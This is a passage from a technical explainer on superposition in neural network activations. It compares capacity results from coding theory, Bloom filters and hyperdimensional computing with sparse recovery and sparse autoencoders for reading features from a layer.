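# Lessons from coding theory and hyperdimensional computing for reading neural network internals

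## What superposition is and what the four older fields offer

In superposition, a neural network layer stores features along overlapping directions, usually more features than it has dimensions, in a way that still lets a decoder recover them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Superposition matters to interpretability researchers, who study the internals of networks, because it would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. Error-correcting codes, Bloom filters, random projections and hyperdimensional computing also use overlapping patterns, but by design, and the theory of each covers how to recover the contents and how much will fit.

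### Activations as sums of feature directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. For each input, each of a layer's d neurons outputs one number, and these numbers form the layer's activation vector, a point in d-dimensional space. The easiest network to interpret would give each feature its own neuron. Some image networks have neurons that come close to this, such as those that detect curves, but neurons dedicated to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

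Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from a different picture, in which a feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space and a neuron is just one possible direction. Write w₁, …, wₙ for the directions of n features and x₁, …, xₙ for how strongly each feature is active on the current input. The activation vector is then a weighted sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

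The list of directions, one per column of a matrix W, is called the dictionary. The number n can be far larger than d, but only a small number k of the x values are nonzero on any one input. This property, called sparsity, is plausible for natural data because most sentences are not in French and do not mention a particular musician.

Some direct evidence suggests that activations add up like this. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave a vision model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result. Across ten further examples, the match was better than a baseline for the activations but not for the raw pixels. The sample is small, and a result for two objects does not show that thousands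 of features would add up in the same way.

If n is larger than d, some directions must overlap, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Overlap has a cost. Suppose that a decoder estimates feature i by taking the inner product of h with a readout vector vᵢ. The result is

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with the readout. Features that are zero on this input add no interference, which is why sparsity helps so much.

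Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate superposition with colour in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They place red, green and blue in a plane as three arrows 120 degrees apart. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because equal amounts of the three primaries cancel. No decoder can tell the two colours apart from the point alone. If every permitted colour uses at most two primaries, each point corresponds to exactly one colour, but this restriction excludes salmon and white.

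Neurons can respond to several features even without superposition. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a definition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover each feature to within a stated error.

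### The toy models of 2022

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to early studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, and its mathematics to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements. Elhage and colleagues added a clear demonstration in a trained network.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a very small network trained to compress n feature values into d dimensions and then reconstruct them. The reconstructed values were ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and errors on more important features were weighted more heavily. A version without the ReLU always kept the d most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. With five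 features and two dimensions, the ReLU version also kept only the top two when features were dense. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The ReLU makes this possible because it treats positive and negative interference differently. When one feature is active and its direction points away from another's, the other feature's readout is negative, and the ReLU sets it to the correct value, zero. A slightly negative constant in b lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too. Interference causes significant errors only when several features are active at once, which is rare in sparse data.

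Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of these findings would carry over to real networks. Their paper nevertheless set off the effort to recover feature dictionaries from language models.

### Two features on one axis

The smallest case, a layer with one dimension and two features, shows most of the main ideas of superposition. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability a and inactive (0) otherwise. The layer stores the first feature in the direction +1 and the second in the direction −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

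| Active features | Probability | h | Decoder's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − a)² | 0 | neither (correct) |
| first only | a(1 − a) | +1 | first only (correct) |
| second only | a(1 − a) | −1 | second only (correct) |
| both | a² | 0 | neither (wrong on both) |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, so its average squared error on each feature is a². Always guessing the feature's average would give an error equal to the feature's variance, a(1 − a). The decoder therefore leaves a² / [a(1 − a)] = a/(1 − a) of the variance unexplained. This share is about 1% for a feature active one time in a hundred, and it shrinks towards zero as features become rarer.

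A linear readout takes one fixed weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant. Here it has only h to work with. The covariance of x₁ with h is a(1 − a), and the variance of h is 2a(1 − a), since both features contribute to it equally. The share of variance that the best linear readout explains is the squared correlation:

[a(1 − a)]² ÷ [a(1 − a) × 2a(1 − a)] = 1/2

The probability a cancels, so the answer is one half however rare the features are. The best linear prediction of x₁ is a + h/2. For rare features, this is roughly one half when the first feature is active and roughly minus one half when the second is. As a falls, these errors and the feature itself become rarer in proportion, so their ratio stays the same. The ReLU avoids the negative predictions simply by setting negative values to zero, which a linear function cannot do.

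Sharing the axis is worthwhile only if it produces less error than giving the axis to one feature and dropping the other. Shi and colleagues put the total error of the shared code at 2a², against a for a dedicated code that always reads the dropped feature as absent, so sharing is better when a is below one half. They point out that guessing the dropped feature's average would be a fairer baseline. Its error is a(1 − a), which lowers the break-even point to one third.

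### Four fields that study sharing by design

Error-correcting codes protect messages against noise. *The Fundamental Question* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2014) describes the standard setting, in which a sender turns a message into a longer string called a codeword, a noisy channel corrupts some of its symbols, and the receiver's decoder tries to recover the message. For example, one code repeats each bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If 010 arrives, the decoder picks the nearest codeword, 000, and reads a 0. The two codewords differ in three places, and this minimum distance determines how many errors the decoder can correct. It can correct one flipped bit but not two, because two flips would turn 000 into a string nearer to 111. In general, a decoder can correct (D − 1)/2 errors when the minimum distance D is odd. A code with less redundancy adds a single parity bit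 to four message bits. Its minimum distance is only 2, so the receiver can detect one flip but cannot tell where it happened.

A Bloom filter records which items belong to a set, using a short row of bits instead of a full list. Suppose a fixed rule assigns two positions to every word. Adding "cat" switches on bits 2 and 7, and adding "dog" switches on bits 4 and 7. If the positions for "fox" are 2 and 4, looking it up returns a match even though nobody added it, because both bits are already on. The filter never misses a word that was added, because that word's bits are always on. Each word's codeword is its set of positions, and a set of neurons could serve as a codeword in the same way. The rate of false matches can be calculated from the size of the filter and the number of items in it.

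Random projections compress long vectors by multiplying them with a random matrix, and they work because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. If two vectors each have 10,000 entries, set to +1 or −1 by coin toss, they will agree in about half their positions, and their cosine will typically be about 0.01 in size, where zero means a right angle. With 100 entries, the typical cosine is 0.1. A space of d dimensions has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A dictionary of directions drawn at random is a random code. Theorists use random codes to model superposition, and experimenters use them as a control.

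Hyperdimensional computing, also called vector-symbolic architectures, uses long random vectors as symbols and combines them by arithmetic. Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, applied that name to a family of models from the 1990s. The two main operations are bundling and binding. Bundling adds vectors, and the sum stays similar to each of them. Binding combines two vectors into one that resembles neither, for instance by multiplying them entry by entry. With p = (1, −1, 1, −1) and q = (1, 1, −1, −1), the bundle is (2, 0, 0, −2), whose cosine with each of p and q is 0.71. The bound vector is (1, −1, −1, 1), whose cosine with each is zero. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, explain that binding is needed because bundling loses information about which symbols belong together. A scene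 with a red square and a blue circle has the same bundle of four symbols as a scene with a blue square and a red circle. Binding each colour to its shape before bundling the two pairs gives the scenes different vectors. An approximate inverse of binding can then recover the colour that went with a given shape.

### A layer as a channel, without the codebook

Coding terms apply fairly directly to a network layer. The earlier layers act as the sender, and the message is the list of features active on the current input. Each feature has a codeword, which is either a direction or a set of neurons. The decoder may be the next layer or an external tool that a researcher adds, and the two may not be equally powerful. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes one small trained network in these terms, with a sparse codeword over neurons for each feature and a linear decoder.

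Noise in a neural network differs from noise on a telephone line, which corrupts a codeword from outside. In a layer, much of the disturbance to one feature comes from the other features, because the network sends k codewords at once and adds them up. Guarantees also depend on the noise model. Hamming's model permits any pattern of errors up to a fixed number, while Shannon's flips symbols at random with known probability. The two-feature code has no worst-case guarantee if both features may be active together, yet it is nearly perfect on average when they are rare and independent. A worst-case theorem can therefore underestimate how well a trained network performs if the network never encounters the worst case.

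The largest difference is who knows the code. The sender and receiver in Guruswami and colleagues exchange only transmissions, but they agree on the code beforehand. An engineer who builds a Bloom filter likewise chooses the rule that assigns items to positions. An interpreter of a trained network has the weights and can record as many activations as needed, but there is no codebook. In Klindt and colleagues' account, the central problem is that the true features are unknown, so interpreters have to infer them and then judge the result by a proxy, such as whether people find the recovered features interpretable.

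One of the two main tools in this work is the linear probe, a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. To look for "this text is French", a researcher collects activations on French and other texts and fits the weights that best predict the label. Researchers can only probe for properties they have thought of in advance. A poor score also does not show that the feature is missing. A probe on the axis of the two-feature code explains only half the variance of a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

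A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained, without labels, to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. From an activation vector h, it computes z = ReLU(Uh + b), a list of coefficients that should be mostly zero, and then rebuilds h as Dz + c. The columns of D are an estimate of the dictionary. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to bring the rebuilt vector close to h, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps z sparse. The researcher chooses the number of columns, and neither that number nor the number of columns ever used is a count of the model's features. For example, Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million columns, of which roughly 12 million were ever in use.

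### Stored, readable, computed

Claims about how many features a network "has" can refer to features it stores, features that can be read from it, or features it computes. A layer stores a distinction if its activation vectors differ between the cases. Whether the distinction can be read depends on which decoders are allowed. Computing a feature means producing one that the earlier representation did not already carry.

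The one-axis code shows how storing, reading and computing features differ. It stores which feature is active when only one is, and a ReLU decoder can read this, although a linear readout does so badly. No decoder can distinguish "both active" from "neither active", since h is 0 in both cases. Adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), computes a new feature, "exactly one of the two is active". But no later layer that receives only h can compute "both are active", because h doesn't store that information.

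The interesting claim about larger networks is that they compute in superposition, meaning that a layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Without sharing, each feature would have needed two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative.

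A function can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues report a result of Hänni and colleagues that, in suitable random, untrained layers, a linear readout can recover whether any given pair of input features is active together. A probe that finds such a pair in a trained network may therefore have found something that training did not put there. To learn whether later layers rely on it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

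## What capacity results allow a layer of 4,096 dimensions to hold

With a dictionary of a million features and 100 active on each input, the width a layer needs for a decoder to recover the active features ranges from about 2,000 dimensions to more than 37,000. Whether 4,096 dimensions are enough depends on the kind of decoder, whether it must handle every possible set of 100 features or only most sets, and how many mistakes it may make.

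A layer of 4,096 numbers has enough room to specify which 100 features were chosen from a million, but the hard part is reading those features back out of a sum. There are about 10⁴⁴² possible choices, so specifying one takes 1,468 bits, which the layer could hold even if each number carried a single bit.

### Why a million directions fit but their sums may be unreadable

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, proved in 1984, explains why a layer can hold so many nearly perpendicular directions. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) applies a version based on random matrices with d rows, in which every entry is +1/√d or −1/√d. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix almost always preserves its length to within a small percentage, however many entries the vector had. If the matrix preserves the lengths of n perpendicular unit vectors and of the differences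 between them, it also roughly preserves the angles between them, so the results are n nearly perpendicular vectors in only d dimensions.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short direct proof that the number of nearly orthogonal directions, n, can grow exponentially with the dimension, d. The cosine between two random sign vectors is an average of d coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and its absolute value exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). A dictionary of n features has about n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most n²exp(−dμ²/2). For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this chance is below 1% at μ = 0.126. Allowing cosines up to 0.2 would, by the same calculation, make room for 6 × 10¹⁶ directions.

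When k = 100 features are active in a layer of d = 4,096 dimensions, a readout adds up 100 small overlaps. In a random dictionary the overlaps vary in sign and mostly cancel, so the total interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d) = 0.16, against a signal of 1. Some sets of active features interfere much more. For any given feature, the 100 directions most similar to it have an average cosine with it of about 0.06. If those 100 features are active and the given feature is not, it still reads about 6, when even an active feature should read 1.

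The simplest way to exclude such cases is to limit the coherence, which is the largest cosine between any two directions. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) analyses a decoder that counts a feature as active if its readout is at least half the full signal. With coherence μ, an active feature's readout is at least 1 − kμ and an inactive one's is at most kμ, so the decoder is always right if μ is below 1/(2k). For k = 100, this requires a coherence below 0.005. No dictionary of this size can achieve that, because a million directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0156 by the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review. Limiting coherence can therefore guarantee correct decoding of at most 32 active features for the best conceivable dictionary, and only three for the random one above.

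Feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues start from a nearly perpendicular dictionary and add the same long vector to every feature direction. They add a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout vector. If both additions have length 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each readout vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own feature's direction. The readouts still work in a wide enough layer, because interference depends only on the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's direction. This construction needs long vectors. If all lengths stay close to 1, the feature directions must again be nearly perpendicular. The construction also helps explain why an SAE's encoder and decoder weights for the same column often differ. The encoder reads the feature and the decoder writes it,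 so neither has to be the "true" direction.

### Sparse recovery: about k log(n/k) dimensions

A sparse-recovery decoder knows the dictionary and searches, for each input, for a small set of features that would produce the observed activation vector. It can succeed only if no two permitted inputs produce the same vector. The standard condition that ensures this is the restricted isometry property. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, define it, a dictionary W has the property of order s with constant δₛ if, for every x with at most s nonzero entries,

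(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖².

If W has the restricted isometry property of order 2k with a constant below 1, two different inputs with at most k active features each cannot give the same activation vector. If they did, W would send their difference, which has at most 2k nonzero entries, to zero, and the property rules this out. If the constant is below about 0.41, an efficient method can also recover the feature values by choosing, from all those that would produce the activation vector, the set with the smallest sum of absolute values.

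Random dictionaries have this property once d is of order k log(n/k). By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss argument, the probability that a random matrix distorts the length of a given vector falls exponentially with d. The proof has to cover all sparse vectors, and the logarithm of the number of ways to choose their 2k nonzero positions is of order k log(n/k). A d of that order therefore makes the failure probability small enough to cover every choice at once. Each choice still allows infinitely many vectors, but checking a finite grid of them is enough because the matrix distorts the lengths of nearby vectors by similar amounts.

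Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the width needed for a million features, with 100 active at once, at about 920 dimensions. This figure is k ln(n/k) for n features with k active, with the unknown constant set to 1, so it shows how the requirement scales but doesn't guarantee that 920 dimensions are enough. In 2012, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a result with explicit constants. For a dictionary with random Gaussian entries, about 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 dimensions are enough to recover any one sparse input with high probability. This gives about 2,000 dimensions for 100 active features, and it allows 227 active features at width 4,096. So 4,096 dimensions are enough for the million-feature case, at least with a random dictionary that the decoder knows. A trained network's dictionary is neither random nor known, and no practical test can confirm restricted isometry for a matrix of this size.

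### One linear readout for every input: nearly k² dimensions

Garg and colleagues study the case where the decoder must be linear. They require the readout vᵢ·h to be within ε of xᵢ for every feature i and every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. They prove that d of order k² log n is enough and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), with constants that depend on ε.

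The upper bound follows from coherence. If every pair of directions has a cosine below ε/k, then k active features produce at most ε of interference. Random directions achieve this at a width of order k² log n/ε², but the constants are large. With ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance that the random draw fails, the proof requires about 2.6 million dimensions for a million features, which is more than the million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

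The lower bound is harder, because it has to cover every possible dictionary and every choice of readouts. Garg and colleagues put all the overlaps vᵢ·wⱼ into an n × n table. Since the table comes from vectors with only d entries, its rank is at most d. The proof then goes as follows:

- A theorem of Alon shows that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry somewhere else. Applied to smaller tables, it shows that any group of n/(4k + 1) features contains an interfering pair, with an overlap above ε/k.
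- If every group of that size contains such a pair, there must be many pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, makes this precise, and it follows that some readout has at least 2k interfering features.
- At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active produces an error above ε.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this lower bound, again with the constant set to 1, to get their second figure of about 20,000 dimensions, and conclude that a width of 4,096 falls far short. But the theorem requires ε to be larger than √5 k^(3/2)/√n, which for k = 100 and n = 1,000,000 means an error above 2.24. A readout that always gives zero is never wrong by more than 1, so a bound for such large errors is uninformative. At ε = 0.5, the theorem applies only up to k = 36, where the same formula gives only 3,700 dimensions. A dictionary would need more than 20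 million features for the theorem to apply to k = 100 at that error level.

Garg and colleagues regard the restriction as minor because they have in mind values of k comparable to log n, which is about 14 for a million features. They also prove a version for features that are either on or off, where each readout only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. They state this version for k below √n, which includes k = 100, but their proof applies Alon's theorem outside its stated range once k exceeds 62.

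A cruder argument does settle the case. Rescale each row of the overlap table so that its diagonal entry is 1. For ε = 0.5, the 99 largest other entries in a row can total at most 0.5 in absolute value, since otherwise some input would line them all up and break the error limit. Every remaining entry is then at most 0.5/99, and the squares in the row add up to no more than

1 + 0.25 + 1,000,000 × (0.5/99)² ≈ 26.8.

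In any n × n table of rank d with ones on the diagonal, the sum of the squares in a row is at least n/d on average. So n/d is at most 26.8, and d is at least about 37,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues were right that 4,096 dimensions are too few, and the shortfall is larger than their figure suggests. With 4,096 dimensions, the same argument allows at most 33 active features.

If features are on or off and each has a freely chosen threshold, a similar calculation gives at least 9,600 dimensions, or at most 65 active features at width 4,096. Adding a ReLU doesn't change this because, as Garg and colleagues point out, a function that never decreases cannot separate two cases that the weighted sum put in the wrong order. In the earlier two-feature code on one axis, the ReLU greatly reduced the squared error, but a threshold of one half would have identified a single active feature just as well.

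### One linear readout for typical inputs: about k log n dimensions

The sets of features that defeat a linear readout may be very rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops the demand that one dictionary work for every set. The active set is fixed first, and then the feature directions are drawn at random. Each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/d, so the interference from k active features has variance at most k/d. The chance that it exceeds ε on one readout is at most 2exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over n readouts gives a sufficient width:

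d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance that any readout fails. The requirement grows with k instead of k² because random interference grows only as √k, while the worst case grows as k. The guarantee also sums over n readouts and not over the 10⁴⁴² possible sets. A typical random dictionary will work for most sets of features, but the bad sets described above still exist.

For a million features, with no outside noise, an error limit of 0.5 and a failure chance of 0.01, the formula requires 153 dimensions per active feature. A layer of 4,096 dimensions can then have 26 active features, and 100 would need about 15,300 dimensions. The formula is slightly pessimistic, and a Gaussian approximation that Vompa also derives raises the limit from 26 to about 31. The approximation closely matches simulations where failures are rare. These simulations used 40,000 trials for each combination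 of settings, with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions.

So a linear readout fails to reach 100 active features at this width, even for typical inputs. But this standard is strict, because it requires every one of the million readouts to be within 0.5 of its true value at the same time. If the interference is roughly Gaussian and every active feature has strength 1, a threshold of 0.5 finds nearly all 100 active features along with about 690 false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves about one false feature and misses about five real ones, which might be accurate enough for a network that can tolerate a few mistakes.

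Small changes in the error criterion or the number of active features can have large effects on capacity. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a formula for networks that compute in superposition. The largest dictionary grows exponentially with d/k, and the error criterion changes the constant in the exponent. Doubling the exponent squares the number of features. Vompa's formula is similarly sensitive. It guarantees a dictionary of about 1.8 million features when 26 are active, but only about 140 when 50 are active, far fewer than the 4,096 that could each have their own dimension.

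Features of unequal strength make the task harder. A single threshold separates active from inactive features only if the weakest active feature is stronger than the two possible errors combined. If some features are active at 0.2 and others at 1, the error limit must fall to 0.1. By the formula, this takes 25 times as many dimensions, so a layer of 4,096 has room for one active feature. The formula overstates the dimensions needed when most features are weak, because the interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths. Outside noise adds to the error, and the total must stay within the same limit.

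The assumption that directions are random is probably the one that fits real networks least well. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. Features such as "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions, so which features are active together is not independent of their directions. This could make interference worse than the formula predicts, or less harmful if the overlap helps both features.

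### Bundled vectors and pooled tests

Hyperdimensional computing researchers worked on this problem before interpretability researchers did. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyzes a network that stores a sequence of k symbols in one vector. Each of n symbols has a random vector. Before adding a new symbol, the network shuffles its memory in a fixed way, which ties each symbol to its position. To read a position, the decoder undoes the right number of shuffles and picks the symbol whose vector matches best. The accuracy depends on n and on the signal-to-noise ratio √(d/k), the inverse of the 0.16 calculated earlier. It is the same whether the entries of the random vectors are signs, Gaussian numbers or mostly zeros.

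With a million symbols and an error rate of 1% per item, the paper's simplest formula gives a capacity of 57 items at width 4,096, and storing 100 items would take about 7,100 dimensions. A tighter approximation raises the capacity at width 4,096 to 66 items. Both approximations become inaccurate when errors are more common, and the full expression gives about 93% accuracy for 100 items at width 4,096. The task is easier than Vompa's because each position is known to hold exactly one symbol, so the decoder only has to find the best match. A feature decoder has to determine whether each of a million features is active, without being given the number of active features.

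Frady and colleagues also trained the encoding and decoding matrices of a network with 1,000 neurons, and it never did better than the theory predicts for random vectors. In some cases, training for too long made it worse. This is evidence that random codes are hard to beat, but the stored sequences were also random, whereas text has structure that a trained network could use.

Clarkson and colleagues prove that on the order of k log n dimensions are enough to test whether an item belongs to a bundle of k random sign vectors. This also holds if the network rounds each entry of the finished sum to +1 or −1. Rounding after every addition is much worse, because after r items an entry agrees with the first item's entry with probability only 1/2 + 1/2ʳ, which is 0.501 for ten items. Their bound for counting exactly how many items two bundles share grows with the product of the bundles' sizes,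 so it grows as k² for two bundles of k items, and the product is 10,000 when k is 100.

Group testing leads to a bound very similar to that of Garg and colleagues. Suppose a laboratory wants to find k infected samples among n by testing d pools, where a pool is positive if it contains at least one infected sample. Each sample's codeword is the set of pools it goes into. In 1964, Kautz and Singleton introduced superimposed codes, in which no codeword lies inside the union of k others. With such a code, an uninfected sample always appears in at least one negative pool. D'yachkov and Rykov proved in 1982 that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log n. In both problems, the k² comes from having to handle every possible set of k.

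A Bloom filter uses the same kind of codeword but allows a small chance of error. Suppose it has 3,800 bits and stores 100 items, each with 27 positions. About half the bits are on, so the chance that all 27 bits of an absent item are on is about one in 100 million. The chance of at least one false match among a million items is then about 1%. For the same chance of failure, Vompa's formula gave 15,300 dimensions. The filter needs fewer because a single zero bit proves that an item is absent, whereas a linear readout can only combine the evidence from all its dimensions. However, a Bloom filter records only whether an item is present, not how strongly.

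The table collects the results for a million features. Apart from the last row, the widths are sufficient but may not be necessary.

| Decoder and guarantee | Width for 100 active features | Active features at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse recovery of one given input, random dictionary | 2,000 | 227 |
| Bloom filter, 99% chance of no false match | 3,800 | 106 |
| Bundled sequence, 99% of items correct (Frady and colleagues) | 7,100 | 57 |
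| Linear readout, one given input, 99% chance that every error is below 0.5 (Vompa) | 15,300 | 26 |
| Linear readout, every input, every error below 0.5 | at least 37,000 | at most 33; proved possible for 3 |

### What the numbers can rule out in a real layer

For a real layer, neither n nor k is known. Uncertainty about n matters less, because n enters these formulas through a logarithm. If the dictionary had a billion features instead of a million, Vompa's limit at width 4,096 would fall only from 26 active features to 19. Doubling k, however, doubles the required width in the most favourable formulas and roughly quadruples it in the least favourable. The number of active columns in an SAE doesn't establish k, because the researcher's settings largely determine that number. Vompa's experiments on two real models, for example, capped the number of active columns at 32.

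The capacity results imply that three claims about a layer of 4,096 dimensions cannot all be true: it holds a million features, any 100 of them can be active together at any strength, and a fixed linear readout recovers each one to within 0.5. If researchers found that linear probes worked this well with 100 features active, the likely explanations would be that the layer has far fewer features or that the combinations the readout gets wrong rarely occur. The second explanation is quite plausible for natural text.

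With 100 active features, a sparse-recovery decoder could succeed on this layer while a linear readout would make mistakes, so poor probe results alone could not rule out a million features. The positive capacity results also don't show that real layers hold that many. They prove that suitable dictionaries exist, or that random ones usually work, but training may not produce a similar one.

It is also unclear whether a network needs all its features to be readable. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons. If that layer had 16,384 neurons and each read one feature, Vompa's formula would have to cover 16,384 readouts instead of a million, and the limit would rise from 26 active features to 34. The other features could be badly garbled in the current layer without affecting those neurons.

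## Sparse-recovery decoders compared with sparse autoencoders

A sparse-recovery decoder that knows the dictionary could read 100 active features from 4,096 dimensions. Interpretability researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead, which estimate the active features in a single pass and also have to learn the dictionary. SAEs recover features poorly on synthetic data where sparse recovery succeeds. From their experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute most of this failure to the learned dictionary. But the single pass also has limits, and it may be part of why the dictionary is bad.

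### Decoding one input at a time

One standard form of sparse recovery, the Lasso, takes an activation vector h and a dictionary W and chooses the feature values x that minimise

½‖h − Wx‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

The first term penalises whatever x leaves unexplained, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves this problem by starting from x = 0 and repeating three steps:

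1. Compute the residual r = h − Wx, the part of h that the current estimate doesn't explain.
2. Take the inner product of r with each feature direction, and add a fixed fraction η of it to that feature's value.
3. Move every value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

FISTA, the fast version, adds momentum by applying each update at a point slightly beyond the latest estimate, in the direction of the last change. It typically needs 100 to 300 iterations. The Lasso is a convex problem, so FISTA reaches the same minimum wherever it starts. It can also drop a feature it included earlier. In the third step, iterative hard thresholding instead keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero.

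Matching pursuit adds one feature at a time. It picks the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the feature's value, subtracts the feature's contribution and repeats.

Suppose a layer with three dimensions stores four features, and a French text mentions a musician in passing. The French feature is active at 1 and the musician feature at 0.4, so the layer's activation vector is h = (1, 0.4, 0).

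| Feature | Direction | Inner product with h | After subtracting French |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spanish | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| musician | (0, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| computer code | (−2/3, −2/3, −1/3) | −0.93 | −0.27 |

A decoder that takes the two largest inner products in one pass picks French and Spanish. Spanish scores 0.8 only because its direction overlaps with French's. Matching pursuit also picks French first, but then subtracts its contribution, leaving (0, 0.4, 0), so the second step picks musician with the correct value.

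Matching pursuit does worse when overlapping features are active together. If a bilingual text has a French feature at 1 and a Spanish feature at 0.5, the first step assigns French 1.4, because the Spanish direction partly overlaps with the French one. The second step then assigns Spanish only 0.18. FISTA adjusts both values together, and with λ = 0.1 it converges to 0.94 and 0.44, which are slightly low because of the penalty.

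### One learned pass

An SAE does roughly what the first iteration of ISTA does. At x = 0 the residual is h, so for non-negative features the first iteration computes ReLU(ηWᵀh − ηλ). This has the same form as ReLU(Uh + b), the part of an SAE that researchers call the encoder, although it decodes h. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) identifies the SAE as a one-layer version of LISTA, a network whose layers imitate ISTA's iterations with learned weights. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA needs 10 to 20 layers to match FISTA.

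One encoder pass is enough if the features don't interfere. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that a plain SAE reaches the optimal sparse solution when the optimal directions are perpendicular, but d dimensions can't hold more than d perpendicular directions. Training can still improve on ISTA's first iteration, because the encoder matrix U need not equal ηWᵀ. In the example, an encoder could correct the mistake by reading Spanish from the third coordinate alone, where French and the musician are both zero.

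However, no choice of weights removes every such error. For a ReLU readout to give the exact value of feature i however strongly any one other feature is active, its weights must have an inner product of 1 with wᵢ and 0 with every other direction. Doing this for all n features would require a matrix of inner products with rank n, but its rank can be at most d, which is less than n.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a more general version of this result for any layer with more features than dimensions and at least two features active at once. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because an SAE does the work of the search once, in training, instead of repeating it for each input. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*,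 prove a related limit for noisy data with features that are on or off. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single weighted sum of h gives the correct probability, for every h, that the feature is active.

These theorems show that there is a gap, but it could still be small. In experiments with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, O'Neill and colleagues gave every method the true dictionary. Per-input optimisation recovered the features best, and an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary SAE encoder. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), however, a one-pass encoder recovered known features accurately at widths where compressed sensing predicts recovery is possible. But the feature directions in that experiment were also learned during training, so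 they could adapt to the encoder. An SAE cannot change the directions in the network it is applied to.

### Features in unfamiliar combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when familiar features occur in new combinations. Each synthetic activation vector was a sum of k active features out of n, built from a random dictionary with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. Whenever this feature was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A classifier could therefore do well in training by relying on those other features, but the test removed that shortcut.

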